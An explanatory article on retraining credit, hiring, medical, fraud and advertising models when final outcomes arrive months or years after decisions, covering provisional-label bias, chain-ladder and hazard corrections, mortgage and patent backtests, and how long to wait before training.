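# Updating Models Frequently When the True Outcomes Arrive Years Later

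## Why outcomes lag behind model updates

Banks, employers, hospitals and online platforms use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay, a new employee will stay or a patient will have a heart attack. Developers fit such a model to past cases with recorded outcomes. The outcome it is trained to predict is called its label, for example "defaulted within two years". Because conditions change, developers usually retrain the model by adding the newest records, fitting it again and replacing the old version. The time between versions is the update interval, which may be a year, a month or a day.

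The label delay is the time between a decision, such as approving a loan, and its final outcome. In many fields, this delay lasts years. When it is much longer than the time between model updates, developers have to retrain on records in which most of the recent cases don't have a final outcome yet.

A cohort is the set of cases that entered in the same period, such as all the loans from one month (lenders say "vintage"). A horizon is the fixed age at which an outcome counts as final. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-year horizon for mortgage defaults, so a mortgage from 2020 that the borrower keeps paying gets its final label only in 2027. A cohort's maturity is the share of its eventual events, such as defaults, that have already happened and been recorded. Drift is a real change over time, either in the population or in how its features (facts known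 when the decision was made, such as income) relate to outcomes.

Drift and low maturity are hard to tell apart, because both affect the newest cohorts. If few of last year's loans have defaulted, the loans may be safer or may not have had time to default. Yin and colleagues point to the 2008 housing crisis, when default rates changed tenfold while the most exposed vintages were still young.

### Loans, new employees and patients

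Consumer credit has a fairly well-defined delay. FICO, which produces a widely used American credit score, explains in *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* that it uses two copies of each consumer's credit file, taken 24 months apart. It takes the score's inputs from the earlier copy and uses the later one, which shows how the consumer paid in between, to classify each person as a good or bad payer. VantageScore (2022), a competing score, defines "bad" as 90 days or more past due and "good" as never more than 30 days late, so a borrower who was once 60 days late falls in neither group.

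A lender learns of a missed payment within weeks and can record a serious default after a few months, but it can classify a borrower as good only after the full period for judging repayment has ended.

In hiring, the earliest records are mostly of the employer's own choices. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company first recorded whether it interviewed an applicant, then whether it made an offer and whether the applicant accepted. It rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire. Performance ratings and promotions came later and for very few people. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, 296 had a rating. Li and colleagues trained their main models to predict hiring, and could compare the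 scores with later performance ratings only for those 296 people.

Other employers use retention as the label. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) describes a Mexican hiring platform that gives applicants a psychometric test and predicts whether each will stay beyond 90 days. The data from three of its clients include that outcome for 8,119 applications, all from before the firms began screening with the platform's models. None of the 172,242 later applications has a recorded retention outcome.

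Ninety days is a sensible horizon for judging hires in some jobs. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, covers low-skill service jobs with several weeks of training and a median stay of 99 days. For most jobs, ninety days is short. The median American worker had been with the same employer for 3.9 years in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), and that figure covers only jobs still under way. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) proposes checking decisions to hire software engineers against supervisors' ratings, defects and the quality of code review at 90 and 180 days.

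Even a complete employment record can fail to show whether a worker and a firm were a good match. In *Human Capital in Context*, Choi and Milone (2026) treat fit as something both sides discover as the job goes on, and they estimate it from when jobs end. They concede that length of stay is an imperfect sign of fit, since a poor match may last because moving is costly and an excellent one may end because it went so well.

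Medicine has the longest delays of the three. QRISK, a score used in England, estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The doctor can record age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking at the appointment, but the outcome may be a decade away. The company that owns QRISK usually updates it every April, according to NHS Health Check, the English check-up program that uses the score. By the time a patient's ten-year result is known, about ten newer versions will normally have appeared.

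### A monthly model and a 24-month outcome

Suppose a lender trains a new version of its model on the first day of every month, using all records up to the evening before, and makes all of that month's loan decisions with it. The label is whether a loan defaults, meaning it becomes 90 days past due, within 24 months of its start.

The 1 January 2024 version approves loans throughout January. The last of these loans reaches 24 months on 31 January 2026, so the 1 February 2026 version is the first that the lender can train on the complete January 2024 cohort. In between, the lender has trained 24 other versions, from February 2024 to January 2026. The lender can therefore grade the January 2024 version on all its loans only two years after it stopped using that version.

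The training data have the same gap. On 1 February 2026 they look like this:

| Loans from | Age on 1 February 2026 | State of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 and earlier | 24 months or more | Final |
| February 2024 | 23 to 24 months | Nearly complete |
| February 2025 | 11 to 12 months | Defaults from the first year only |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months or less | No default possible yet |

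The last row follows from the definition of default. If the first installment is due a month after the loan starts, a three-month-old loan cannot be 90 days past due, so those three cohorts show a default rate of zero whatever the quality of the loans.

Twenty-four monthly cohorts are unfinished. They make up 40% of the cohorts if the lender trains on the last five years of loans, and two thirds if it trains on the last three. The lender can leave them out, but then its newest training example is two years old. Or it can keep them and provisionally label loans that haven't defaulted so far as "no default", which makes recent loans look safer than they are.

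The number of model versions replaced before a cohort's outcomes are final is roughly the horizon divided by the update interval. For the lender, which updates monthly and has a 24-month horizon, that is 24. Daily training would raise it to about 730, and a mortgage model updated monthly with a seven-year horizon would have 84. Not all real lenders update on a fixed schedule. Upstart, an American company that uses AI to assess borrowers, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it updates its model throughout the year and announces only the major releases, such as its "Model 25".

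### Why developers retrain before the outcomes are in

Payment fraud gives the strongest reason to update models quickly, because the people being predicted respond to the model. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reported that Stripe, a payments company, announced with the second version of its fraud-detection product that it would train and evaluate new models every day because fraud changes so quickly. Stripe's current documentation also lists changes in a merchant's products and customers as reasons to retrain that merchant's custom model.

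Fraud labels also arrive late, though by months rather than years, because someone has to notice the charge and dispute it. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual delay at one to six months. A team that releases a new model every day would release roughly 30 to 180 newer versions before the label arrives. Banks face a further delay because regulated institutions must test and validate a model before they use it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer when both delays are counted.

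A developer who watches the features of new transactions can see that customers have changed without waiting for labels, but not that the same kind of purchase has become riskier. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift to the data and hiding the labels for periods of 30 to 180 days. A set of warning signals that needed no labels detected the drift every time the features themselves had shifted. The signals missed it when only the relation between features and fraud had changed, which was unavoidable because nothing they measured had moved. This limitation matters most with fraudsters, who try to make their transactions resemble ordinary ones.

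Medical models become outdated more slowly. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia, in southern Poland, from 2010 to 2020. A model fitted to earlier patients predicted too many deaths among the most recent fifth, but it still ranked them well by risk. Of 37 adjusted associations between a risk factor and death, 15 changed significantly between the two periods, but the changes partly offset one another, leaving mostly a shift in the overall death rate. Re-estimating the model's baseline would correct that shift and take much less work than building a new model.

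Treatment changes over longer periods. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a systematic review of risk scores for people with type 2 diabetes, attributes the declining accuracy of older scores partly to the spread of statins and newer diabetes drugs, better control of risk factors and a changing mix of patients. It recommends periodic updating and local recalibration as standard practice.

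This explains why a developer may prefer a model with partly incomplete data to a complete one that is two years out of date, even though the missing outcomes won't arrive any sooner. The length of the update interval has to be calculated separately, and the shortest possible interval is not always best.

### Early research on late labels

Computer scientists first studied the problem in data streams, where a model must predict each case as it arrives. In *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback*, Mesterharm (2005) considered a learner that has to make several new predictions before it finds out whether an old one was right. He gave two simple ways to adapt an ordinary online learner, one for cases that an adversary picks and one for cases drawn at random from a distribution. He also worked out how the delay affects the guaranteed limit on mistakes.

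Later work in this field calls the delay verification latency. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) describes null latency, in which the label comes at once, as the most common assumption in research on active learning, where the algorithm chooses which cases to have labeled. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (2020) defines the opposite case, extreme latency, as one in which the learner gets labels only at the start, if at all, and must then follow a drifting population without them. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) treats a label that never arrives as having an infinite delay. Streams then fall into four settings, according to whether labels come at once or late and whether all or only some of them come. Prati and de Faria (2026), in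 *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that researchers have least explored the setting where labels are late and incomplete.

That setting is also the closest to lending, but the fit is poor in one respect. Yin and colleagues observe that work on drift detection under label delay assumes a label is missing until the correct, final one arrives. A loan file instead contains "no default" from the first day, and that entry may change in month 19.

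### Four problems with one loan book

The lender's labels can have problems besides lateness. On 1 February 2026, a loan from August 2025 has had about six months of regular payments, and its outcome is not yet known. If the lender refused an applicant in August, it will never know whether that person would have defaulted, a problem researchers call selective labels. Another borrower got a loan at a high interest rate because the model rated the borrower as risky, and the larger installments may have helped cause the default that followed. This is a case of performative prediction, where predicting an outcome changes it. Finally, a lender that does not want to wait two years may train its model on a proxy label, such as "missed a payment in the first three months", instead of default.

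Waiting will give the loan from August 2025 its final label in August 2027, but the refused applicant will still have none. FICO found something similar among consumers who had debts in collection or adverse public records but had never had a credit account. After 24 months, only 18.8% of them had a repayment record that FICO could classify. FICO doubted that the other 81.2% would behave the same way, because lenders had probably approved the 18.8% for their high incomes or assets, or had given them tightly controlled products such as secured cards.

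Waiting does not help with the expensive loan either, because the borrower defaulted at the high rate, and no later record will show what they would have done at a lower one. The label for a missed payment in the first three months was final in month four, and by month 24 it will be no better a proxy for default. To predict defaults, the lender has to retrain on the defaults themselves.

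## Counting outcomes that have not happened yet

A young loan's "no default" label is provisional because the loan may still default later. A loan that has defaulted stays a default whatever the borrower does afterwards. The errors in provisional labels are therefore all missed defaults, which make young cohorts look safer than they are.

### Late labels and provisional labels

Provisional labels make the lender's estimate too low even when default rates have not changed. Delay alone does not cause this bias. If the lender instead left the outcome blank until a loan reached 24 months, its newest default rate would describe loans made two years earlier. That estimate would be too low if default rates had risen since, but right if they had stayed the same.

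Deleting only the undecided loans makes matters worse, because the loans that remain are nearly all defaults. If 50 of the 1,000 loans from February 2025 have defaulted after a year, only those 50 and any loans repaid early have a final label, so the cohort's default rate would appear close to 100%. The lender has to either drop or correct the whole cohort.

Card fraud has the same gap on a shorter timescale. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) gives the example of a network with 10,000 fraudulent payments a month, of which card issuers eventually report 4,000. Only 2,500 of those reports have arrived when the network trains its model, so the reported frauds have a maturity of 62.5%. The other 6,000 frauds are never reported, because the issuer declined the payment or nobody filed a report.

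Late labels also make it hard to measure how well a deployed model works. Prati and de Faria propose counting each pending case with the model's own probabilities, so a payment with a 30% predicted chance of fraud counts as 0.3 of a fraud until its label arrives. This works to the extent that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of such payments really are fraudulent. In their experiments, the method recovered the model's true recall (the share of actual cases it catches) in some real settings, but only partly corrected the estimate of its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). If the model's probabilities become outdated, the estimates can become less reliable too, because they come from those probabilities.

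### A decline that did not happen

Suppose a lender judges loans after four years, and 10% of the loans in every annual cohort default by then. Nothing changes from year to year. Of these defaults, 20% happen by the end of the first year, 50% by the end of the second and 80% by the end of the third.

| Age of cohort | Maturity | Defaults recorded so far | Recorded rate divided by maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
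| 4 years | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 years | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 years | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 year | 20% | 2% | 10% |

The recorded rates fall from 10% to 2%, and a model trained on them would learn that newer loans are five times safer. Dividing each rate by the cohort's maturity removes the false decline.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of maturity. If the lender believes that the newest cohort is 25% mature when it is 20% mature, it divides 2% by 0.25 and gets 8% instead of 10%, which looks like a drop of a fifth. The same five-point mistake for the three-year-old cohort (85% in place of 80%) gives 9.4%, so mistakes about maturity matter most for the youngest cohorts. A larger cohort does not help, because with a million loans the lender would still get 8%, only more precisely. Yin and colleagues prove more generally, for their own estimator, that misjudging the youngest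 cohort's maturity leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies random variation. In a one-year-old cohort of 1,000 loans, the lender expects 20 defaults so far, but the count could easily be four or five higher or lower by chance. That difference would move the estimated default rate by about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for typical chance variation in a complete cohort of the same size. Pooling the cohorts reduces this error if the true rate has stayed steady. The lender's four cohorts of 1,000 loans have had 250 defaults so far, and their maturities add up to 2.5 complete cohorts, or 2,500 loans, so the estimate is again 10%. Insurers call this the Cape Cod method.

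Training a classifier requires a label for each loan as well as a rate for the cohort. Of 1,000 loans in the newest cohort, 980 have not defaulted, and 80 of those will, so each has an 8.2% chance of a later default. In the three-year-old cohort, 920 have not defaulted and 20 will, a chance of 2.2%. The developer can use these fractions as labels instead of marking every such loan "no". Since the chance also depends on the borrower, the developer fits a model, uses it to recalculate each loan's fraction, and fits it again on the new fractions.

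### One model for whether, another for when

Much of this method comes from advertising. An advertiser may pay only when a click on an ad leads to a purchase, called a conversion, so the seller of the ad space needs to predict which clicks will convert. The purchase can come up to a month after the click. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) handles this by adding a second model for the delay. A click without a purchase then counts as a negative example only if it is old, because a recent click may still convert.

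Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the model in full. The "whether" part is a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns the features of a click into a probability *p* that it ever converts. The "when" part assumes that the delays of converting clicks follow an exponential distribution, in which conversions are most frequent at the start and tail off at a constant rate λ. The average delay is 1/λ. Each click then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model:

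- A click that converted after *d* days contributes *p* × λe^(−λ*d*), the chance that it converts multiplied by the density of that delay.
- A click that is *a* days old and has not converted contributes (1 − *p*) + *p* × e^(−λ*a*). It may never convert, or it may be going to convert but take longer than *a* days.

The developer multiplies the terms for all clicks to get the joint likelihood, then searches for the coefficients of both parts that maximize it.

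Suppose a click has a 10% chance of converting and an average delay of five days. If it has not converted after one day, it still has an 8.3% chance of converting later. After 20 days, that chance is 0.2%, so treating the click as a "no" does almost no harm. The calculation is the same as for the loans above, with 1 − e^(−λ*a*) as the maturity.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit a model of this kind with the expectation-maximization algorithm. They give each unconverted click a hidden variable for whether it will eventually convert. The algorithm uses the current model to estimate the probability that each of these clicks will convert, refits both parts of the model using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Because real delays often follow shapes other than the exponential and repeat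 in cycles, they drop the exponential assumption and learn the shape of the delay from the data for each ad and user. Their model predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real data set.

The exponential shape fits lending poorly too, since it puts the most defaults at the start of a loan, when a 90-day default is not yet possible. Safari and colleagues also list the assumption that the conversion probability is fixed over time, which matters more for frequent updates. The model relies on this assumption to separate clicks that are slow to convert from clicks that will never convert, but the assumption fails under drift.

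### The chain ladder

Insurers met the problem long before advertisers, because they must set aside money for accidents that have happened but whose claims have not all come in. Their standard method, the chain ladder, projects a young cohort forward by assuming that it will grow as earlier ones did once they had reached its present age. For a lender, it starts from a table of cumulative defaults per 1,000 loans:

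| Loans from | By year 1 | By year 2 | By year 3 | By year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 2023 | 24 | 60 | 96 | |
| 2024 | 18 | 45 | | |
| 2025 | 30 | | | |

The lender works out how much defaults grow from each age to the next, using every cohort that has reached both ages. From year 1 to year 2, total defaults in the three oldest cohorts grew from 62 to 155, a factor of 2.5. The factor is 176/110, or 1.6, from year 2 to year 3, and 1.25 from year 3 to year 4. The lender then multiplies each cohort's latest figure by the factors for the ages it has not yet reached. This projects 30 × 2.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 150 defaults per 1,000 by year 4 for the 2025 cohort, 90 for the 2024 cohort and 120 for the 2023 cohort.

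The recorded rates for 2022 to 2025 fall steadily, from 10% to 9.6%, 4.5% and 3%. The completed rates are 10%, 12%, 9% and 15%, so the newest cohort is the worst. The method uses the older cohorts to estimate the maturity of a one-year-old cohort as 20% (one divided by five). It assumes that defaults arrive on the same timetable in every cohort, and its estimate for 2025 depends on 30 defaults and on a last factor calculated from a single cohort.

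### Hazard models

A loan can also end without a default, for example because the borrower refinances it. Early repayment is a competing risk because it rules out a later default. A competing-risks hazard model estimates separate hazards for default and early repayment. The hazard of default at a given age is the chance that a loan still open at that age defaults in the next month.

To estimate the hazards, the analyst splits each loan's history to date into months. A three-month-old loan provides evidence about its first three months but not about month 20, so the analyst does not have to record "no default" for a month that has not happened. All cohorts share one age pattern for each kind of exit. Multipliers then raise or lower that pattern for a particular cohort, for features such as the credit score, and for conditions such as unemployment.

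The analyst turns the hazards into a default rate by following a loan month by month. Suppose each month 0.5% of open loans default and 1.5% are repaid early, so 98% stay open. In month 1 the chance of default is 0.5%, in month 2 it is 98% of 0.5%, and so on. Over 24 months these chances add up to 9.6%. If nobody repaid early, the total would be 11.3%, because more loans would stay open long enough to default. For a loan still open after 12 months, the same sum over the remaining 12 months gives 5.4%.

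Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, use the same arithmetic for conversions, with time buckets in place of months and one neural network output per bucket. A click counts towards a bucket only if it had not converted earlier, because the hazard covers only clicks that could still convert. They warn that without this rule each output would drift towards the overall chance of converting in that bucket, and multiplying the outputs would no longer give a valid probability. Their model beat simpler ones trained only on fully matured labels, but it also learned from an extra signal of user engagement, so the gain does not come from the hazards alone.

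### Backtests on mortgages, patents, small-business loans and court cases

Yin and colleagues compared these corrections in November 2026 on four collections of American records. They chose old ones so that the final outcomes were already known:

| Records | Number | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages from Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from lenders | 4.2 million, 1999–2019 | Default | 7 years |
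| Patent applications | 1.9 million, 2001–2019 | Patent granted | 6 years |
| Loans backed by the Small Business Administration | 1.4 million, 1991–2019 | Lender writes off the loan | 6 years |
| Federal civil court cases | 3.9 million, 1989–2016 | Settlement | 3 years |

Each test is a backtest. For the mortgages, the researchers went back to the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, kept only the outcomes dated up to that day, and estimated the default rates of the six youngest vintages. They then checked the estimates against what happened later. From 2013 on, when scoring cohort rates, they counted only defaults up to February 2020 to keep the pandemic out of the comparison.

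In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults at each of the 13 dates, changing only the labels or how the model handled them. They tested it on 50,000 other loans from each of the six youngest vintages. The table gives the median error of the predicted seven-year default rate, as a share of the true rate. One row uses the method of Yang, Zhan and Li (2020), which sets a waiting time after each click to balance correct labels against fresh data, then reweights the examples to account for later conversions.

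| Training labels or method | Dates 2006–2012 | Dates 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes (not available at the time) | 3% | 3% |
| Provisional labels | 66% | 59% |
| Mature cohorts only | 78% | 116% |
| Chapelle's delayed-feedback model | 38% | 23% |
| Elapsed-time weights (Yang and colleagues) | 56% | 53% |
| Labels corrected with chain-ladder maturity | 49% | 26% |
| Hazard model without economic data | 71% | 144% |

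With provisional labels, the predicted default rates were far too low, typically about a third of the true rate in the crisis years. Using only mature cohorts was worse. In 2006–2012, those cohorts dated from before the worst of the housing boom, so the classifier predicted about a quarter of the defaults that occurred. After 2012, they included the crisis vintages, so it predicted about 1.6 times as many defaults as occurred.

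Correcting for maturity helped much less during the crisis. Chapelle's model and the maturity-corrected labels cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% at the 2006–2012 dates. The predicted rates at those earlier dates stayed too low because many of the later defaults came from a fall in house prices that was not in the early records.

A second experiment, which estimated cohort rates directly, supports this explanation. A competing-risks hazard model that included house prices and unemployment had a median error of 51% at the crisis dates when it assumed that both would continue as in the previous 12 months. The error was 15% when the model used their actual later values, which no lender could have known. After 2012, the model's error under the first assumption was 17%, compared with 35% for the chain ladder.

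On patents, the hazard model's error was 3.4% and the chain ladder's was 26%. Part of the hazard model's advantage came from a measure of the patent office's backlog that included the applications the model was predicting. When the measure excluded them, the model's error was 7.5%. The hazard classifier in the table above, with its 144% error, had no economic data and applied the age pattern of the crisis vintages to all later vintages.

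The mortgage and patent results are exploratory. For mortgages, the researchers had decided in advance to compare their most elaborate method with the chain ladder, and they found no significant difference. AI agents then audited the code and found that a loan's recorded age restarts when the lender modifies the loan. With the ages corrected, two statistical tests of the same comparison gave conflicting results.

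They therefore published a time-stamped copy of their hypotheses, methods and thresholds for the small-business loans and court cases before downloading the data. In this replication, maturity-corrected labels cut the error of the predicted cohort rates by 73% on the loans and 91% on the court cases. That is strong evidence that correcting the labels is better than not correcting them, though uncorrected provisional labels are a weak baseline. The evidence for which correction to use is more mixed. The hazard model was clearly better than the researchers' own method on the court cases. On the loans, it passed their test only because the file gives placeholder dates for early repayments before mid-2005, and it failed when they fitted it to the months with real dates. Adding economic data, which had helped on mortgages, increased the error in both new data sets by 13–17%.

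### Why more data made the training window worse

Many systems choose how much history to train on automatically. An adaptive window compares the newest data with successively older data and stops extending when the older data look different. A drift detector such as ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") uses a similar comparison to raise an alarm and discard data from before the change. These methods assume that labels are final.

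In the four cohorts with a constant 10% default rate, the newest shows 2% and the next 5%. With 100 loans in each, that is about two defaults against five, which could be luck, so the window would probably grow. With 10,000 loans in each, it is about 200 against 500. The comparison correctly detects a difference, but that difference comes from the cohorts' ages. The window then shrinks to the newest cohort alone and gives a default rate of 2%, which is 80% too low. Averaging all four uncorrected cohorts would have given 6.25%, which is 37.5% too low.

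Yin and colleagues prove that with enough data this collapse becomes almost certain, even without drift. In 972 simulated settings, the typical error of a standard adaptive window rose from 54% with 1,000 cases per cohort to 80% with a million. When they divided by maturity before comparing, the error fell from 18% to 1% over the same range. With 10,000 mortgages per vintage, the uncorrected window held about three vintages and had an error of 79%. With 200,000 per vintage, it held only the youngest, and the error was 90%. Correcting for maturity reduced that to 50%. The best corrected window picked with hindsight had an error of 44%, so choosing the window by rule added little error.

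The effect on drift alarms was less clear. On the mortgage records, ADWIN raised 89 alarms for a falling default rate when it used final outcomes. With provisional labels it raised 120, of which 15 matched no true alarm. With corrected labels it raised only two to four false alarms, but it missed 6 to 16 real changes, whereas it had missed none with provisional labels. In the replication, correction reduced the total number of false and missed alarms. Correction also brought one warning forward by a year. Page–Hinkley, another detector, flagged the 2005–2008 rise in defaults in September 2006 with true outcomes, in December 2007 with chain-ladder labels and in December 2008 with provisional labels.

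### When outcomes arrive at a new speed

Every correction so far assumes that new cohorts follow the timetable of older ones. If a lender's newest loans default sooner than before, perhaps because it now lends to people with smaller savings, the chain ladder projects a higher total from the extra early defaults. Yin and colleagues calculate an example with a seven-year horizon, where a cohort has been observed for two years and its defaults arrive 30% faster than usual. The chain ladder overstates the cohort's final default rate by 19%, so if the true rate had fallen by 10%, the lender's estimate would show a rise of 7%.

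In a cohort's first years, doubling the risk of default and making defaults happen sooner can produce nearly identical records. Higher risk multiplies the number of defaults at every age by the same factor, while faster defaults move the whole curve to earlier ages. The lender can tell the two apart by the curve's shape only if the curve bends, and a typical default curve hardly bends in its first years.

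In the researchers' example, half of all eventual defaults arrive within five years, and a cohort followed for two years of a seven-year horizon is about 24% mature. If the lender must learn the cohort's speed from those two years of data, the margin of error on its estimate is 7.6 times wider than if it already knew the speed. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the lender would need 58 times as much data to make up the difference. After four years, when the cohort is 57% mature, the margin is 3.8 times wider. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and early data are more informative when outcomes start very slowly.

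The researchers also tried estimating a separate speed for each real cohort, smoothed towards the speeds of neighboring older cohorts. Patent decisions were a good test because applications filed in 2004–2008 waited longer than earlier ones, and later ones moved faster again. Once the faster pace had lasted a few years, these speeds roughly halved the remaining error, but they increased it at the turning point. For the youngest applications in 2011 and 2012, the method estimated that 34% and 40% would become patents, but about two thirds did. Across the four data sets, separate speeds did not improve the estimates significantly. The replication ruled out an improvement of 15% or more for the small-business loans, but not for the court cases.

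Yin and colleagues recommend correcting provisional labels first, then using a standard hazard model, and adding economic data or cohort speeds only if a backtest shows they help. They also caution that no method's extrapolation can be checked against the cohort's own records. If 2% of a cohort has defaulted and 10% has repaid early, those records are consistent with a final default rate anywhere from 2% to 90%. They built 90% intervals from the method's past errors to show the uncertainty, but these contained the true rate for only 77% of the court-case cohorts tested.

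Using a single maturity for each cohort also leaves the ranking of individuals within the cohort almost unchanged. Suppose one kind of startup typically takes five years to be sold or listed and another takes ten. A model trained in mid-2026 on companies founded between 2019 and 2023 would rank the slower kind first only if it succeeded 30% more often within ten years. In the mortgage backtests, the crisis-era classifiers underestimated defaults more for borrowers with high credit scores, who tended to default later, and correcting by cohort barely helped. The researchers tried giving each loan its own maturity based on its features, but this failed the test they had specified in advance.

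Payment networks have the same difficulty, since fraud reports arrive at different speeds depending on the issuer, transaction type and country. Dhama adds that fraudsters can exploit this by concentrating their attacks where labels arrive slowest.

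## How often to retrain when labels are late

Correcting provisional labels lets a lender train on younger cohorts, but the lender still has to decide how old a loan must be before training on it (the wait) and how often to retrain. These choices are separate, since a lender can release a new version every day and still train only on loans that are at least two years old.

While a version is in use, the average age of its newest training loans is the wait, plus the time the lender takes to test and approve it, plus half the update interval. With a 24-month wait and one month for testing and approval, the average age is 31 months for yearly updates, 25.5 months for monthly updates and 25 months for daily updates. Moving from monthly to daily updates makes the newest training loans only two weeks newer. Cutting the wait to 12 months would make them a year newer, but their labels would be incomplete.

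### Drift bias, label bias and variance

Suppose a lender wants to estimate today's default rate from a cohort that has just reached the end of the wait. The error has three sources:

- Drift bias is the difference between that cohort's true rate and today's. It grows with the wait if conditions keep moving in one direction.
- Label bias is the error that remains because some labels are not final. It shrinks with the wait and disappears at the horizon.
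- Variance is chance variation. It is largest for young cohorts, which have few defaults to count.

They combine as follows:

expected squared error = (drift bias + label bias)² + variance

In the example below, the true rate is 10% today and has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a month. The lender uses one cohort of 1,000 loans and divides the cohort's recorded rate by its maturity, as in the previous section, but overestimates the maturity of each unfinished cohort by five percentage points. All errors are in percentage points, and the last column is the square root of the expected squared error.

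| Wait | True maturity | Drift bias | Label bias | Chance variation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 50% | −1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 18 months | 80% | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 100% | −2.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The best of these waits is 12 months. Extending the wait from 6 to 12 months removes about 1.6 points of label bias and adds 0.6 points of drift bias. Extending it to 18 months removes only 0.3 more points of label bias and adds another 0.6 points of drift bias. An intermediate wait gives the lowest error when the first months of waiting remove more error than they add and the last months add more than they remove.

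That is not always the case. If the default rate is steady, there is no drift bias, so the lender should wait the full 24 months. If the lender knows the maturities exactly and has 100,000 loans in each cohort, there is no label bias and little variance, so six months is the best of the four waits.

The two biases can also offset each other. If the default rate had been falling by 0.1 points a month to today's 10%, the same lender with a 12-month wait would estimate 10.2%. Its mistake about maturity would cancel nearly all of the error from drift, so a backtest from those years would make its method look better than it is.

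In the previous section's backtests on real mortgages, training only on mature cohorts and training on uncorrected provisional labels both did worse at the crisis dates than training on corrected labels.

### When waiting costs data

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, proves a related result in which waiting costs data instead of freshness. He assumes that the developer has a fixed period *T* to collect *n* cases. If each case needs a wait of *W* before the developer reads its label, only the share 1 − *W*/*T* of the cases is usable. The chance that a label is wrong starts at ν and shrinks exponentially at a rate β as the wait gets longer. The model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best model of its type, is then at most

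C₁ν²e^(−2β*W*) + C₂*d* / [*n*(1 − *W*/*T*)]

where *d* measures how flexible the model is and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the label bias, which falls with the wait. The second is the variance, which grows without limit as the wait approaches *T*. Some waiting beats none if 2βC₁ν² is larger than C₂*d*/(*Tn*), which means that early labels are often wrong, they improve quickly and the developer has plenty of data.

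In a simulation with these assumptions built in, excess error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at a wait of six time units, then rose again. Gaikwad found no such minimum in conversion logs from the advertising company Criteo, which cover about 16 million clicks with delays of up to 30 days. A classifier trained on provisional labels after a short wait was about two points worse on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, than one trained on final labels. The gap shrank steadily as the wait grew and had closed by 30 days.

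That test could not have shown any harm from waiting, because Gaikwad used the same clicks for every wait and split them at random into training and test sets, so the training data never became outdated. The result is good evidence that incomplete labels reduce accuracy, but advertisers can't use it to decide how long to wait. Gaikwad estimates that the labels available after 12 hours already carried about 45% of the information in the final ones.

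Gaikwad also considers paying to get some labels early. His rule gives priority to cases where plausible models disagree and the label is likely to be late. In simulations, it beat choosing cases at random, by disagreement alone or by expected delay alone, at every budget. A bank could get early labels for card fraud by phoning customers about suspicious payments, but it can't do this for loans, because a default that will happen next year hasn't happened yet.

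### What stale labels cost

In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, a 2024 conference paper, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues measured how much late labels reduce accuracy when conditions change. They trained image classifiers on ordered streams of images. At each step, the model classified a new batch of 64 or 128 images, received the labels for a batch from 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps earlier, and then trained for a fixed amount of computation. The table shows the final accuracy on new images, in percent.

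| Images | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, classified by location | 20.3 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Photos of landmarks | 24.1 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| Satellite images | 63.0 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Yearbook portraits | 97.0 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 63.0 |

The effect of delayed labels depended on the kind of drift. On landmarks, a delay of only ten steps caused most of the loss in accuracy, while satellite images changed slowly and accuracy fell gradually. In the yearbooks, men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. The model with immediate labels soon recovered, but the models with delayed labels kept making mistakes for much longer.

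The new images were available at once, without labels, so the researchers tried 12 existing methods that learn from unlabeled data. These included training on the model's own guesses and adjusting the model to each new batch. With the same computing budget, none of the 12 did better than ignoring the new images and training on the late labels.

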